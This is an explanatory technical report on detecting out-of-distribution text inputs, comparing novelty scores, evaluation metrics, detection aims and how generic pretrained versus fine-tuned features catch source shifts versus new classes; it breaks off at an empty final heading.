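# Generic and task-specific representations for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

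## Background: features, novelty scores and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying, while a trained model is in use, inputs that are unlike its training data. An ordinary classifier must assign every input to one of its classes, and it often does so with high probability. A detector is a separate computation, usually much smaller, that runs alongside the classifier and gives each input a score. When the score crosses a threshold, the system can withhold its answer, ask a person, or send the input to another model.

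Suppose developers train a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, using long reviews from a single website. In use, it receives a tweet that says "saw it twice, would go again tonight" and a question that somebody typed into the wrong box, "can I deduct a home office if I rent?" The classifier labels each one "positive" or "negative".

A new review from the same website is an in-distribution (ID) input because it shares its source and classes with the training data. The tweet and the tax question are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ from the training data in class, source or both. The tweet fits one of the two classes and differs only in source, length and style. This is a non-semantic shift, which some papers call background shift or covariate shift. The tax question fits neither class, so it shows a semantic shift, a change in what the label depends on,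 which typically means a class absent from training. It also reads nothing like a review, so it has both kinds of shift.

For a semantic shift with little else changed, Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, give the example of a flight-booking assistant that receives a request for meal vouchers. The customers and their phrasing are the same, and only the intent is new. For the opposite case they compare film reviews with book reviews, where the words of praise stay put while "movie" becomes "book". They make the distinction formal by splitting the representation of an input $x$ into a semantic part $\phi_s(x)$ and a background part $\phi_b(x)$. With $y$ for the label,

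$$p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)=p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\neq p(\phi_s(x)).$$

In this idealised division, only the semantic part carries information about the label. In practice, if most of the horror reviews on the training website happen to be negative, genre also carries information about the label, even though it looks like background. Arora and colleagues therefore classify a pair of datasets by whichever shift is more prominent.

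Usage of "OOD" also varies. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, mostly reserve the term for inputs whose true label lies outside the training classes, which implies a view about which shifts a detector should flag. This report uses the term for both kinds of shift.

### Generic and tuned features

Most text classifiers begin as a pretrained model. In pretraining, developers train a large network on unlabelled text, using a task whose answers come from the text itself, such as predicting hidden words. Much of the early work on detecting OOD text used two such networks, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). The base version of each has twelve layers, and every layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). To represent a whole text as a single vector, one can take the last layer's vector for a special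 marker token or average the vectors of all the tokens. This single vector is called the text's representation, or its features. Texts with similar properties tend to have vectors that are close together, so distance can be used to measure unfamiliarity.

To turn the network into a classifier, developers add a classification head. This is a small layer that computes one number per class, the logit, from the feature vector $z$:

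$$f_c(x)=w_c^\top z+b_c .$$

Each class $c$ has its own weights $w_c$ and offset $b_c$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples, here the film reviews, and it usually adjusts both the head and the network underneath.

The pretrained and fine-tuned versions of the network each produce a feature vector for the same review. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, write $M_\theta(x)$ for the vector from the pretrained network and $M_{\theta^*}(x)$ for the vector after fine-tuning has changed the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta^*$. The first vector holds generic features, which papers also call task-agnostic, pretrained or frozen. The second holds tuned features, also called task-specific or fine-tuned.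 A system that uses both vectors has to keep the original network and run each input through both networks.

The word "pretrained" can mislead readers of older papers. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses "pre-trained classifier" to mean one already trained on the task's own labels, so its features are tuned to that task.

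*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a common kind of detector as having two components, one that extracts a representation and one that maps the representation to a score. The two components can be chosen largely separately. The same distance formula works on both generic and tuned features, and comparing the features is fair only if the formula stays fixed.

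### The basic scores

A novelty score is a number that increases as an input looks less familiar. Every formula below follows this convention, even where the original paper uses the opposite one.

The oldest of these scores uses only the classifier's output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the class that the model picks. As a novelty score it becomes

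$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_c p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

With two classes, the larger probability is at least 0.5, so the score runs from 0 to 0.5. Its weakness is that softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns a modest gap between them into near-certainty. Softmax also depends only on the gaps between logits. If one text gets logits of 6 and 1 and another gets 3 and −2, the gap is 5 for both, so both have a maximum probability of 0.993 and get the same score.

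The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall level of the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-T\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T} .$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant, often 1. For the two texts above, the energies are −6.007 and −3.007, so the second looks more novel. Liu and colleagues give a similar, real example from a classifier of everyday photographs. A familiar image and a picture of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

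They explain that ordinary training pushes down the energy of the training data. But the standard classification loss depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them changes the energy without changing the loss. Training therefore tends to give familiar inputs low energy but does not guarantee it, so one has to check. Both scores need a head trained on the task, so pretrained features alone cannot supply them.

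Distance scores work directly on the feature vectors. The most common one in this literature is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the nearest class centre in units of the training features' own spread. Lee and colleagues brought it to deep classifiers. From $N$ training examples with feature vectors $z_i$, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$, one computes a mean for each class and a single covariance matrix that all the classes share:

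$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

The score of a new input with features $z$ is then

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) .$$

Strictly, this is the squared distance, as Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) note in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. Taking the square root changes the size of a threshold or an average but not the ranking of inputs.

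A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Suppose the positive reviews have mean (3, 1) and the negative ones have mean (−3, 1). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ then divides the squared difference in each coordinate by the variance of that coordinate.

An input at (5, 1) differs from the positive mean by (2, 0), so its score is 2²/4 = 1. An input at (3, 3) differs by (0, 2), so its score is 2²/0.25 = 16. The negative mean is farther away in both cases (16 and 25), so the minimum comes from the positive one. Both inputs are at Euclidean distance 2 from the positive mean, but the second scores as far more novel because it departs in a direction in which the training reviews hardly vary. If the coordinates were correlated, the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ would make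 the same correction along slanted directions.

Without labels there are no class means. One can still compute the mean $\mu$ of all the training features and their covariance around it:

$$s_{\text{one}}(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma_{\text{all}}^{-1}(z-\mu), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top+\lambda I .$$

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) apply this form to the frozen features of recent vision and language models in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible when the training features barely vary in some direction. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) call the one-mean version "marginal" in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*.

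In the worked example, with equally many positive and negative reviews, the single mean sits at (0, 1). The variance of the first coordinate rises from 4 to 13, because it now includes the gap between the two classes. Leaving out $\lambda$, the scores are these:

| Features of the input | Ordinary distance to nearest class mean | Score with class means | Score with one mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
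| (3, 3) | 2 | 16 | 16.7 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 2.25 | 0 |

The last row shows the drawback of not using labels. An input halfway between the classes gets the lowest possible novelty score, even though there may be few training reviews there.

Both versions assume that the features are roughly Gaussian, but real features often are not. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, attribute part of the problem to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary strongly in some models, and recommend dividing each vector by its length before computing anything else. *ReMaD* (2026), a paper on adapting classifiers to new domains, still describes the basic formula, the squared distance to the nearest class centre, as the standard construction.

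The nearest-neighbour score drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length one, sort the training vectors by their distance from the new input, and read off the distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(z)=\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}-\bar z_{(k)} \right\rVert .$$

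Here $\bar z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training vector after scaling. The score needs no labels and no matrix inverse, but someone has to choose $k$; Sun and colleagues use 50 for an image dataset with ten classes and 200 for one with a hundred. Computing the score also requires the stored training vectors. *ReMaD* counts this as a drawback that grows with the dataset. Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search takes milliseconds even over billions of images, but the vectors still have to be stored.

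The last basic score does without a classifier. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and a text full of improbable tokens is unfamiliar. For a text of $n$ tokens the usual measure is perplexity:

$$s_{\text{LM}}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big) .$$

If the model gives every token of a review a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and it rises to 200 for the tax question if every token gets 1/200. Dividing by $n$ stops long texts from looking novel merely because they are long. Arora and colleagues first train the language model further on the ID texts, without their labels, so that it gives familiar text a higher probability. They warn that repetition makes a text more probable, so a repetitive text can look familiar when it is not.

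### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers measure a detector by scoring OOD inputs and ID inputs held out from training, then checking how well the scores separate the two groups. Suppose five ID film reviews score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five OOD texts score 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. The five OOD texts and five reviews form 25 possible pairs. The OOD texts scoring 5, 6 and 7 each outscore four of the reviews, and those scoring 9 and 10 outscore all five, which makes 22 pairs. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88. A perfect detector reaches 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

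FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Accepting four of the five reviews would reach only 80%, so the threshold must rise to 8 to accept the fifth. That threshold also accepts the OOD texts scoring 5, 6 and 7, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%. The one odd review causes all of these errors. If it had scored 4.5, AUROC would be 1 and FPR95 would be 0. The same detector can therefore look quite different on the two measures.

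Papers use the name FAR95 for two different measures. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, use it to mean FPR95. Arora and colleagues use it to mean the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, catching every OOD text means flagging every score of 5 or more. That wrongly flags one of the five reviews, so their measure gives 20%, while the usual one gives 60%. Podolskiy and colleagues report both measures. AUROC doesn't have this ambiguity because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same when every score is reversed and the two groups swap roles.

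The sign of the score also varies. Lee, Liu, Sun and Chen, with their respective colleagues, use a confidence score, which is a novelty score with its sign reversed, so low values mean OOD. Podolskiy and colleagues reject inputs with high values. Zhou and colleagues state that higher scores mean OOD, but they print the Mahalanobis score with a minus sign, which makes it higher for familiar inputs. Anyone copying a formula can check its direction by running it on a few inputs of known origin before relying on it.

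Scores computed from generic features tend to detect changes of source, style or format but miss new classes, while scores computed from tuned features tend to do the reverse.

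## Deciding which kinds of novelty the detector should flag

Developers can't tell which score, or which kind of features, is better until they decide what counts as novel. Suppose the film-review classifier receives a tweet that praises a film, and the detector flags it. The tweet's score is the same either way, but the flag is correct if the developers want a warning about any new source and a false alarm if they only want warnings about inputs that fit no class.

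The kinds of novelty a detector should flag can change how it ranks against other detectors. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested 21 methods on one image classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes. TempScale, which uses softmax confidence after rescaling the logits, ranked twelfth when the OOD images showed new classes, but first when most of them showed familiar classes that had been restyled, corrupted or otherwise altered. With the same change in images, SHE, which compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class, fell from seventh to sixteenth.

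### Perplexity and confidence rank in opposite order

The founding experiment for text, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* by Arora and colleagues, compared two detectors built on networks of similar size. The first, which they call density estimation, uses the perplexity of a GPT-2 language model adapted to the ID texts. The second, which they call calibration, uses the maximum softmax probability of a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on the ID labels.

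They tested both on 14 pairs of datasets, two with new classes and twelve with a new source. Some pairs use SNLI, MNLI or RTE, which are datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives AUROC for six pairs.

| Training data | OOD data | Perplexity | Maximum softmax | Change in classifier's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
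| News, five largest classes | The other 36 news classes | 0.602 | 0.789 | No correct label available |
| DBPedia encyclopedia entries, four classes | The other ten classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | No correct label available |
| SST-2, short film reviews | Yelp, reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| IMDB, long film reviews | SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 | −6.3 |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
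| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |

Perplexity did better than the softmax score on eleven of the twelve changes of source, all except MNLI against RTE, and worse on both new-class pairs. Two pairs are weak evidence that the softmax score is better at detecting new classes, but a controlled test showed the same pattern. As Arora and colleagues moved more news classes out of the training set, detection with the softmax score improved. As they appended longer passages of unrelated text to film reviews, using different sources for the ID and OOD reviews, detection with perplexity improved.

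Their explanation follows from their idealised split between a semantic part $\phi_s$ and a background part $\phi_b$. If the two parts are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(y)=p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y)\propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y).$$

The factor $p(\phi_b)$ is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, and an ideal classifier's confidence does not depend on the background. A density, $p(x)=p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$, depends on both parts. This helps when the source changes but probably hurts when only the class changes, because ordinary variation in the background adds noise to the score.

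The experiment changes both the network and the score, so it cannot show how much the features matter. Experiments that change only the features show a similar split.

Whether the softmax score failed on Yelp reviews depends on what the detector is for. The score did little better than guessing (0.575) at flagging them as out-of-distribution, but the SST-2 classifier was confident on these reviews and usually right, labelling them slightly more accurately than reviews from its own source.

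### Three aims

Researchers have defended three aims, which give different instructions for the same inputs:

| Input to the film-review classifier | Flag every shift | Flag new classes only | Flag the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet about a film, classified correctly | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Tweet about a film, classified wrongly | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Tax question | Flag | Flag | Flag |
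| Sarcastic review from the training website, classified wrongly | Accept | Accept | Flag |

They agree only on the tax question.

### The case for flagging every shift

Accuracy often falls on data from an unfamiliar source, and measuring the drop requires labelling a sample. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, for example, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then tested them on photographs with ink on the skin. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points with purple ink and by 9 with black. The two classes were the same as before, so a detector that looks only for new classes would not be expected to flag the inked photographs. The image metadata does not record the ink either, so it can only be detected from the image itself.

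Mondal and colleagues also hold that a detector should catch all such shifts, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) aims to detect both new classes and changed appearance. Arora and colleagues find this approach appealing for healthcare, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a withheld one.

Flagging a source withholds the classifier's correct answers as well as its errors. The SST-2 classifier gets 94.4% of Yelp reviews right, so sending 1,000 of them to a person prevents at most 56 errors and withholds 944 correct answers. It would make 62 errors on 1,000 reviews from its own source, so there is no more reason to flag the Yelp reviews than to flag everything. The SNLI classifier gets only 67.5% of RTE right, so sending 1,000 RTE examples to a person prevents up to 325 errors, compared with 99 on its own source. Flagging a source makes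 sense when accuracy drops this much, or when the developers have no labels from the new source and a mistake would have serious consequences.

### The case for flagging only new classes

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from machine learning's usual goal of generalising beyond the training data. A classifier trained on digits should also recognise them in unfamiliar handwriting, and a detector that rejects those digits prevents this generalisation. The paper's full-spectrum tests therefore count familiar classes in an unfamiliar style as ID, and only new classes as OOD.

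Detectors that score very well on older tests do badly under this rule. In one test, the training data were MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the OOD inputs were images of letters in a similar style. With only MNIST digits as the familiar group, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.888. When Yang and colleagues added digits from postal envelopes and photographed house numbers to the familiar group, the AUROC fell to 0.325, meaning the detector usually rated a random letter as more familiar than a random digit. The size of the fall depends heavily on the share of added digits, which made up 78% of the familiar group.

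Their most practical test uses a classifier that identifies COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one regional image bank. The test treats X-rays from two other sources as familiar and CT scans as OOD. The same softmax score had an AUROC of 0.113 here, so a detector using it would usually send X-rays from a new hospital for review before CT scans.

Recent papers still pursue this aim. *COOkeD* (2025) treats every input without a semantic shift as ID because the classifier should be able to handle it, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes full-spectrum tests. The aim also remains hard to meet. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), detectors that rely on the training distribution drop to an AUROC of about 0.5 when the same change in conditions, such as the weather, affects images of both familiar and new classes.

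The rule is an unreliable guide to what the detector should flag, because accepting X-rays from a new hospital is sensible only if the classifier reads them correctly, and the rule accepts them even if it doesn't.

### The case for flagging the classifier's errors

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) base the decision on whether the classifier is correct. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for input $x$ and $y$ is the true class, the detector should accept $x$ when $f(x)=y$ and flag it when $f(x)\neq y$. It should therefore flag every input from a new class, since the classifier cannot predict that class.

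The other two aims then become special cases. Accepting every restyled input is right if the classifier gets all of them right. Flagging every restyled input, while accepting everything from the training source, is right if the classifier gets all the restyled ones wrong and all the others right. Averly and Chao show how far real classifiers are from either extreme. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a version from CLIP, a model trained on a large and varied collection of captioned images:

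| Familiar ImageNet classes in a new form | Standard ResNet-50, accuracy | CLIP ResNet-50, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 72.4% | 59.5% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| Art and other renditions | 36.2% | 60.6% |
| Photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them | 0.0% | 22.8% |

Whether the detector should accept or reject the renditions depends on which network is running. The standard network gets about 64% of them wrong, so accepting them all would let through mostly wrong answers. CLIP gets about 61% of them right, so rejecting them all would discard mostly right answers.

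Averly and Chao found that, of five detection methods, the plain maximum softmax probability was generally best at separating right answers from wrong ones, on both ordinary and restyled images. No method was consistently best on new classes. They also found that the more accurate a classifier is on restyled images, the better a detector picks out its correct answers. Part of that trend comes from their metric, the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers accepted). A detector that accepts everything has a precision equal to the accuracy $a$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2a/(1+a)$. Its F1 therefore rises from 0.53 at an accuracy of 36.2% to 0.75 at 60.6%, even though it rejects nothing.

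This aim is the closest to what most operators want, and *TrustLoRA* (2025) adopts it under the name failure detection. It requires developers to have true labels for the shifted test inputs and to re-sort those inputs into "accept" and "flag" whenever they change the classifier. A detector built for this aim also won't flag inputs from a new source if the classifier handles them well, which matters if someone has to know where the inputs come from.

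It is reasonable to start by labeling a sample from each expected new source and measuring the model's accuracy on it. The detector should flag a source if accuracy falls badly, but not if it holds up. If the results are mixed, the detector should aim to flag the model's errors rather than everything from that source. If no sample is available and mistakes would be serious, flagging every shift is the cautious choice.

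### Whether common detectors can meet these aims

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual methods are flawed whichever kinds of novelty the detector is meant to flag. Feature distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, and low confidence indicates that the classifier is uncertain which label applies. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

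A network was trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on pictures of dogs. The training task did not require it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Confidence also fails in the opposite direction. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so even a good classifier assigns them low confidence, although they come from the training source. Confidence scores separated these photographs from new-class images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

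Modelling the density of the inputs does not avoid the problem. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate density model makes every dog look far more novel than every cat. That difference is useless to a developer who wants to detect pictures of furniture, and a model that represented only "dog" and "cat" would work better. The right level of detail depends on the user's definition of OOD, which is another reason to settle the definition first.

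The argument is strongest against detectors built from a network trained only on the ID classes. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, though they still find errors in the largest models they tested. The argument is weaker when the detector is meant to flag errors, because uncertainty between labels is at least evidence about errors. Even then, the detector will miss a dog that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence.

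One of their experiments shows the aims in direct conflict. Outlier exposure is a training method in which developers add a set of outlier images and teach the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\,\ell\big(f(x'),u\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ gives each class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. Li and colleagues trained a small network this way on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Detection of new classes improved on most of their test sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of familiar classes that came from other sources or had added noise and blur, because the network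 had learned to make less confident predictions on unfamiliar images in general. A developer who wants the classifier to tolerate new styles would see better detection figures but miss this drop unless the test also measured accuracy on the shifted inputs.

### Building the test pairs

A test pair is a set of held-out ID inputs and a second set of inputs that differs from the first in a known way. Three kinds of pair cover the aims above.

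To isolate a change of source, developers collect inputs from a different source for the same task, with exactly the same classes. For the film-review classifier, these could be tweets about films. Pairing RTE with SNLI or MNLI mixes in a small change of meaning, because RTE has two labels and the others have three. Developers should also record the classifier's accuracy on the new source, since that determines whether the detector should flag it.

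The main contaminant in text is length. IMDB reviews fill a paragraph, while SST-2 reviews run to a sentence or two. When Arora and colleagues trained on IMDB and scored texts by total log-probability, without dividing by length, the AUROC for SST-2 was close to 0 because almost all the short texts scored as more familiar than the long ones. Developers can test for this problem by using length as the novelty score. If its AUROC is far from 0.5 in either direction, a detector could do well on that pair of datasets by measuring length alone, and the developers should compare only texts of similar length.

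In images, resolution and file format can have the same effect. If one set consists of small pictures enlarged to fit the network's input size, blur alone may separate it from the other. Both sets should go through the same resizing and compression.

The genres of MNLI allow a cleaner comparison, because one project collected them all for the same task. Arora and colleagues trained on each of five genres and tested on the other four. Perplexity had AUROCs from 0.606 to 0.927, while the softmax score stayed between 0.453 and 0.592. Accuracy on the unfamiliar genres was between 80.6% and 87.8%, close to the usual level. The source of the text does change here, but most operators would want to tolerate that change.

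To test for new classes alone, developers remove some classes from one dataset before fine-tuning and use them as the OOD set, which keeps source, period and format roughly constant. The most common contaminant is a held-out class that nearly duplicates a training class. If "wellness" stays in training and "healthy living" is held out, many held-out articles would also fit "wellness", and the detector would be penalized for reasonably accepting them. Developers therefore have to read the class names and a sample of inputs, then merge or drop overlapping classes. Averly and Chao used filtered versions of several image datasets for this reason. The choice of held-out classes also affects difficulty, so it is better to repeat the test with several splits.

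Classes held out from the classifier's training can also have appeared in the network's pretraining data. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on images of new classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Detection improved sharply for networks whose pretraining had included that collection, while their ordinary accuracy barely changed. Such a result provides little evidence about how well a network detects classes absent from its pretraining data.

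Inputs from a different task, such as inference questions sent to a sentiment classifier, do not show which kind of novelty a detector responds to. Class, topic, length and format all change together, and any one of them may be enough for the detector to flag the inputs. Yang and colleagues showed that simple features can be enough in such cases by scoring images using only the mean and spread of the activations in a network's first layer, which mostly reflect visual style. With MNIST as the ID data and ordinary photographs as the OOD data, that score had AUROCs above 0.999.

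Arora and colleagues leave out this kind of pair because users usually know what a system is for. Users of a shared inbox or an open text box are less likely to know. For other systems, the pair is still useful as a quick first check, since a detector that fails it is unlikely to pass a harder one.

Developers should report each pair separately, much as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats each corruption or dataset as its own family of shift. The AUROC against a mixed familiar group is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their shares. Suppose a detector's AUROC for held-out classes is 0.95 against ordinary reviews and 0.40 against tweets. The same detector's AUROC is then 0.895 if tweets make up 10% of the familiar group and 0.675 if they make up 50%.

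The table lists the pairs that each aim requires. "Other source" means the same task and classes from another source.

| What the detector is for | Test inputs it should accept | Test inputs it should flag |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of any new source or class | ID test set | Other source; held-out classes |
| Finding new classes while tolerating new styles | ID test set; other source | Held-out classes from the training source and, where available, from the other source |
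| Stopping the classifier's errors | Correctly classified inputs from the ID test set and the other source | Wrongly classified inputs from both; held-out classes |
| Catching inputs meant for another system | ID test set; other source, if accuracy there is good | Different task; held-out classes |

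## Measuring what generic and tuned features each catch

Developers can compute the same out-of-distribution score on the test pairs with a pretrained network and with its fine-tuned copy, so that any difference in the results comes from the features.

### The procedure

Developers first save a copy of the pretrained network, because fine-tuning overwrites it. They fine-tune the other copy on the ID training set and keep the version that is most accurate on ID validation data. Chen and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for five epochs (passes through the training data) and checked validation accuracy after each one. Developers then run every ID training text through both networks, truncating long texts at the same length.

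Developers next choose a layer and a pooling method, which combines many token vectors into one. They should make the same choice for both networks, and make it before they look at the final test pairs. They usually take features from the last layer before the classification head. RoBERTa's head contains a dense layer before the layer that computes the logits, and features taken after that dense layer are worse. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, fine-tuned a classifier of newsgroup posts and tested it on sentences from RTE. The Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 28.5% with features from before the dense layer and 37.3% with features from after it. The pretrained network's features have to come from before the dense layer, because that layer still has random weights.

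After saving the vectors, developers compute the class means $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$ once for each network, including the generic one. For the generic network, the labels only sort the vectors into groups and do not change the network, so "generic" describes the features rather than the whole detector.

Inverting the covariance $\Sigma$ also requires a minimum amount of data. With $N$ training texts in $C$ classes, the rank of $\Sigma$ is at most $N-C$, so a network with 768-number vectors needs at least $768+C$ texts. The 6,920 training reviews that Chen and colleagues took from SST-2 are plenty. With only 500 labelled examples, developers have to add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ or use nearest neighbours instead.

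Developers then score the ID test set and the OOD inputs of each pair. The ID texts have to be new to both networks, because fine-tuning tends to pull the training texts closer to their class means than other texts from the same source. Each network also needs its own threshold, because the distances have different scales, so a distance of 900 may be ordinary in one network and extreme in the other.

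The results for each kind of shift should stay separate here too, because averaging them hides two large differences in opposite directions. Across Chen and colleagues' eight text pairs, generic features had an average FPR95 of 50.3% and tuned features 57.4%.

### Eight pairs of text datasets

Chen and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer's vector for the marker token and averaged the results over five random seeds. Four of their pairs change the source and keep the classes: film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and posts labelled for toxic language (tweets and Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments), each used in both directions. The other four keep the source and add new classes, two with news articles and two with requests to a dialogue assistant. The table gives the FPR95 for each pair, with the mean length of the texts in tokens.

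| ID data (mean length) | OOD data (mean length) | Generic features | Tuned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews (19) | IMDB film reviews (230) | 0.01% | 91.3% |
| IMDB film reviews (230) | SST-2 film reviews (19) | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Tweets (17) | Jigsaw comments (68) | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Jigsaw comments (68) | Tweets (17) | 73.7% | 96.3% |
| **Average, new source** | | **29.9%** | **81.0%** |
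| News Category, five classes (30) | Its other classes (29) | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| AGNews, four classes (23) | Its other classes (21) | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| ROSTD, 12 intents (7) | Unknown intents (7) | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| CLINC, 150 intents (8) | Unknown intents (9) | 73.3% | 12.3% |
| **Average, new classes** | | **70.7%** | **33.9%** |

The generic features do better on all four changes of source, and the tuned features do better on all four sets of new classes. The threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution texts, so an uninformative score would also accept about 95% of OOD texts. The classifier tuned on short film reviews accepts nearly that share of long ones, and the generic features accept nearly that share of texts from new classes of news.

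Results vary widely around the averages. On film reviews, where one source's texts are twelve times as long as the other's, the generic features make almost no errors. Between tweets and Wikipedia comments, the ratio is four, and the generic features accept 44% or 74% of the OOD texts. In the new-class pairs, the lengths nearly match. Length is a real difference between sources, so it is legitimate for a detector to use it. But developers whose new source produces texts of the usual length should not expect an FPR95 near zero.

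Both kinds of features do badly when Jigsaw is the familiar dataset. The generic features have an AUROC of 0.838, so they usually rank a tweet as more novel than a Wikipedia comment, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the comments also accepts nearly three quarters of the tweets. The tuned features have an AUROC of only 0.624. None of the other ten detectors that Chen and colleagues compared accepted fewer than 73.7% of the tweets when accepting 95% of the comments. Varied training data may be the reason, since a detector that has to accept very different comments is likely to accept tweets too.

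ROSTD is an exception in the other direction, because the generic features catch more than two thirds of its new intents. The OOD texts in ROSTD and CLINC are requests that the datasets already label as unknown, whereas Chen and colleagues held out ordinary classes to serve as the OOD texts for the news datasets. The requests labelled unknown may differ from the familiar ones in topic as well as intent, which would make them easier to detect. The held-out news classes are the stricter test, and the tuned features still miss around 60% of the texts in them.

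Which features let through fewer OOD texts overall depends on the mixture that arrives. If a share $s$ of the OOD texts comes from new classes and the rest from new sources, the average figures give

$$\text{generic: } 29.9+40.8\,s, \qquad \text{tuned: } 81.0-47.1\,s,$$

in per cent. The two are equal at $s\approx 0.58$. With mostly new sources, say $s=0.1$, the generic features accept 34% of the OOD texts and the tuned ones 76%. At $s=0.9$ the figures are 67% and 39%. Developers should put in the rates for their own classifier, because the averages here run across very different datasets.

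### Changing the score and the network

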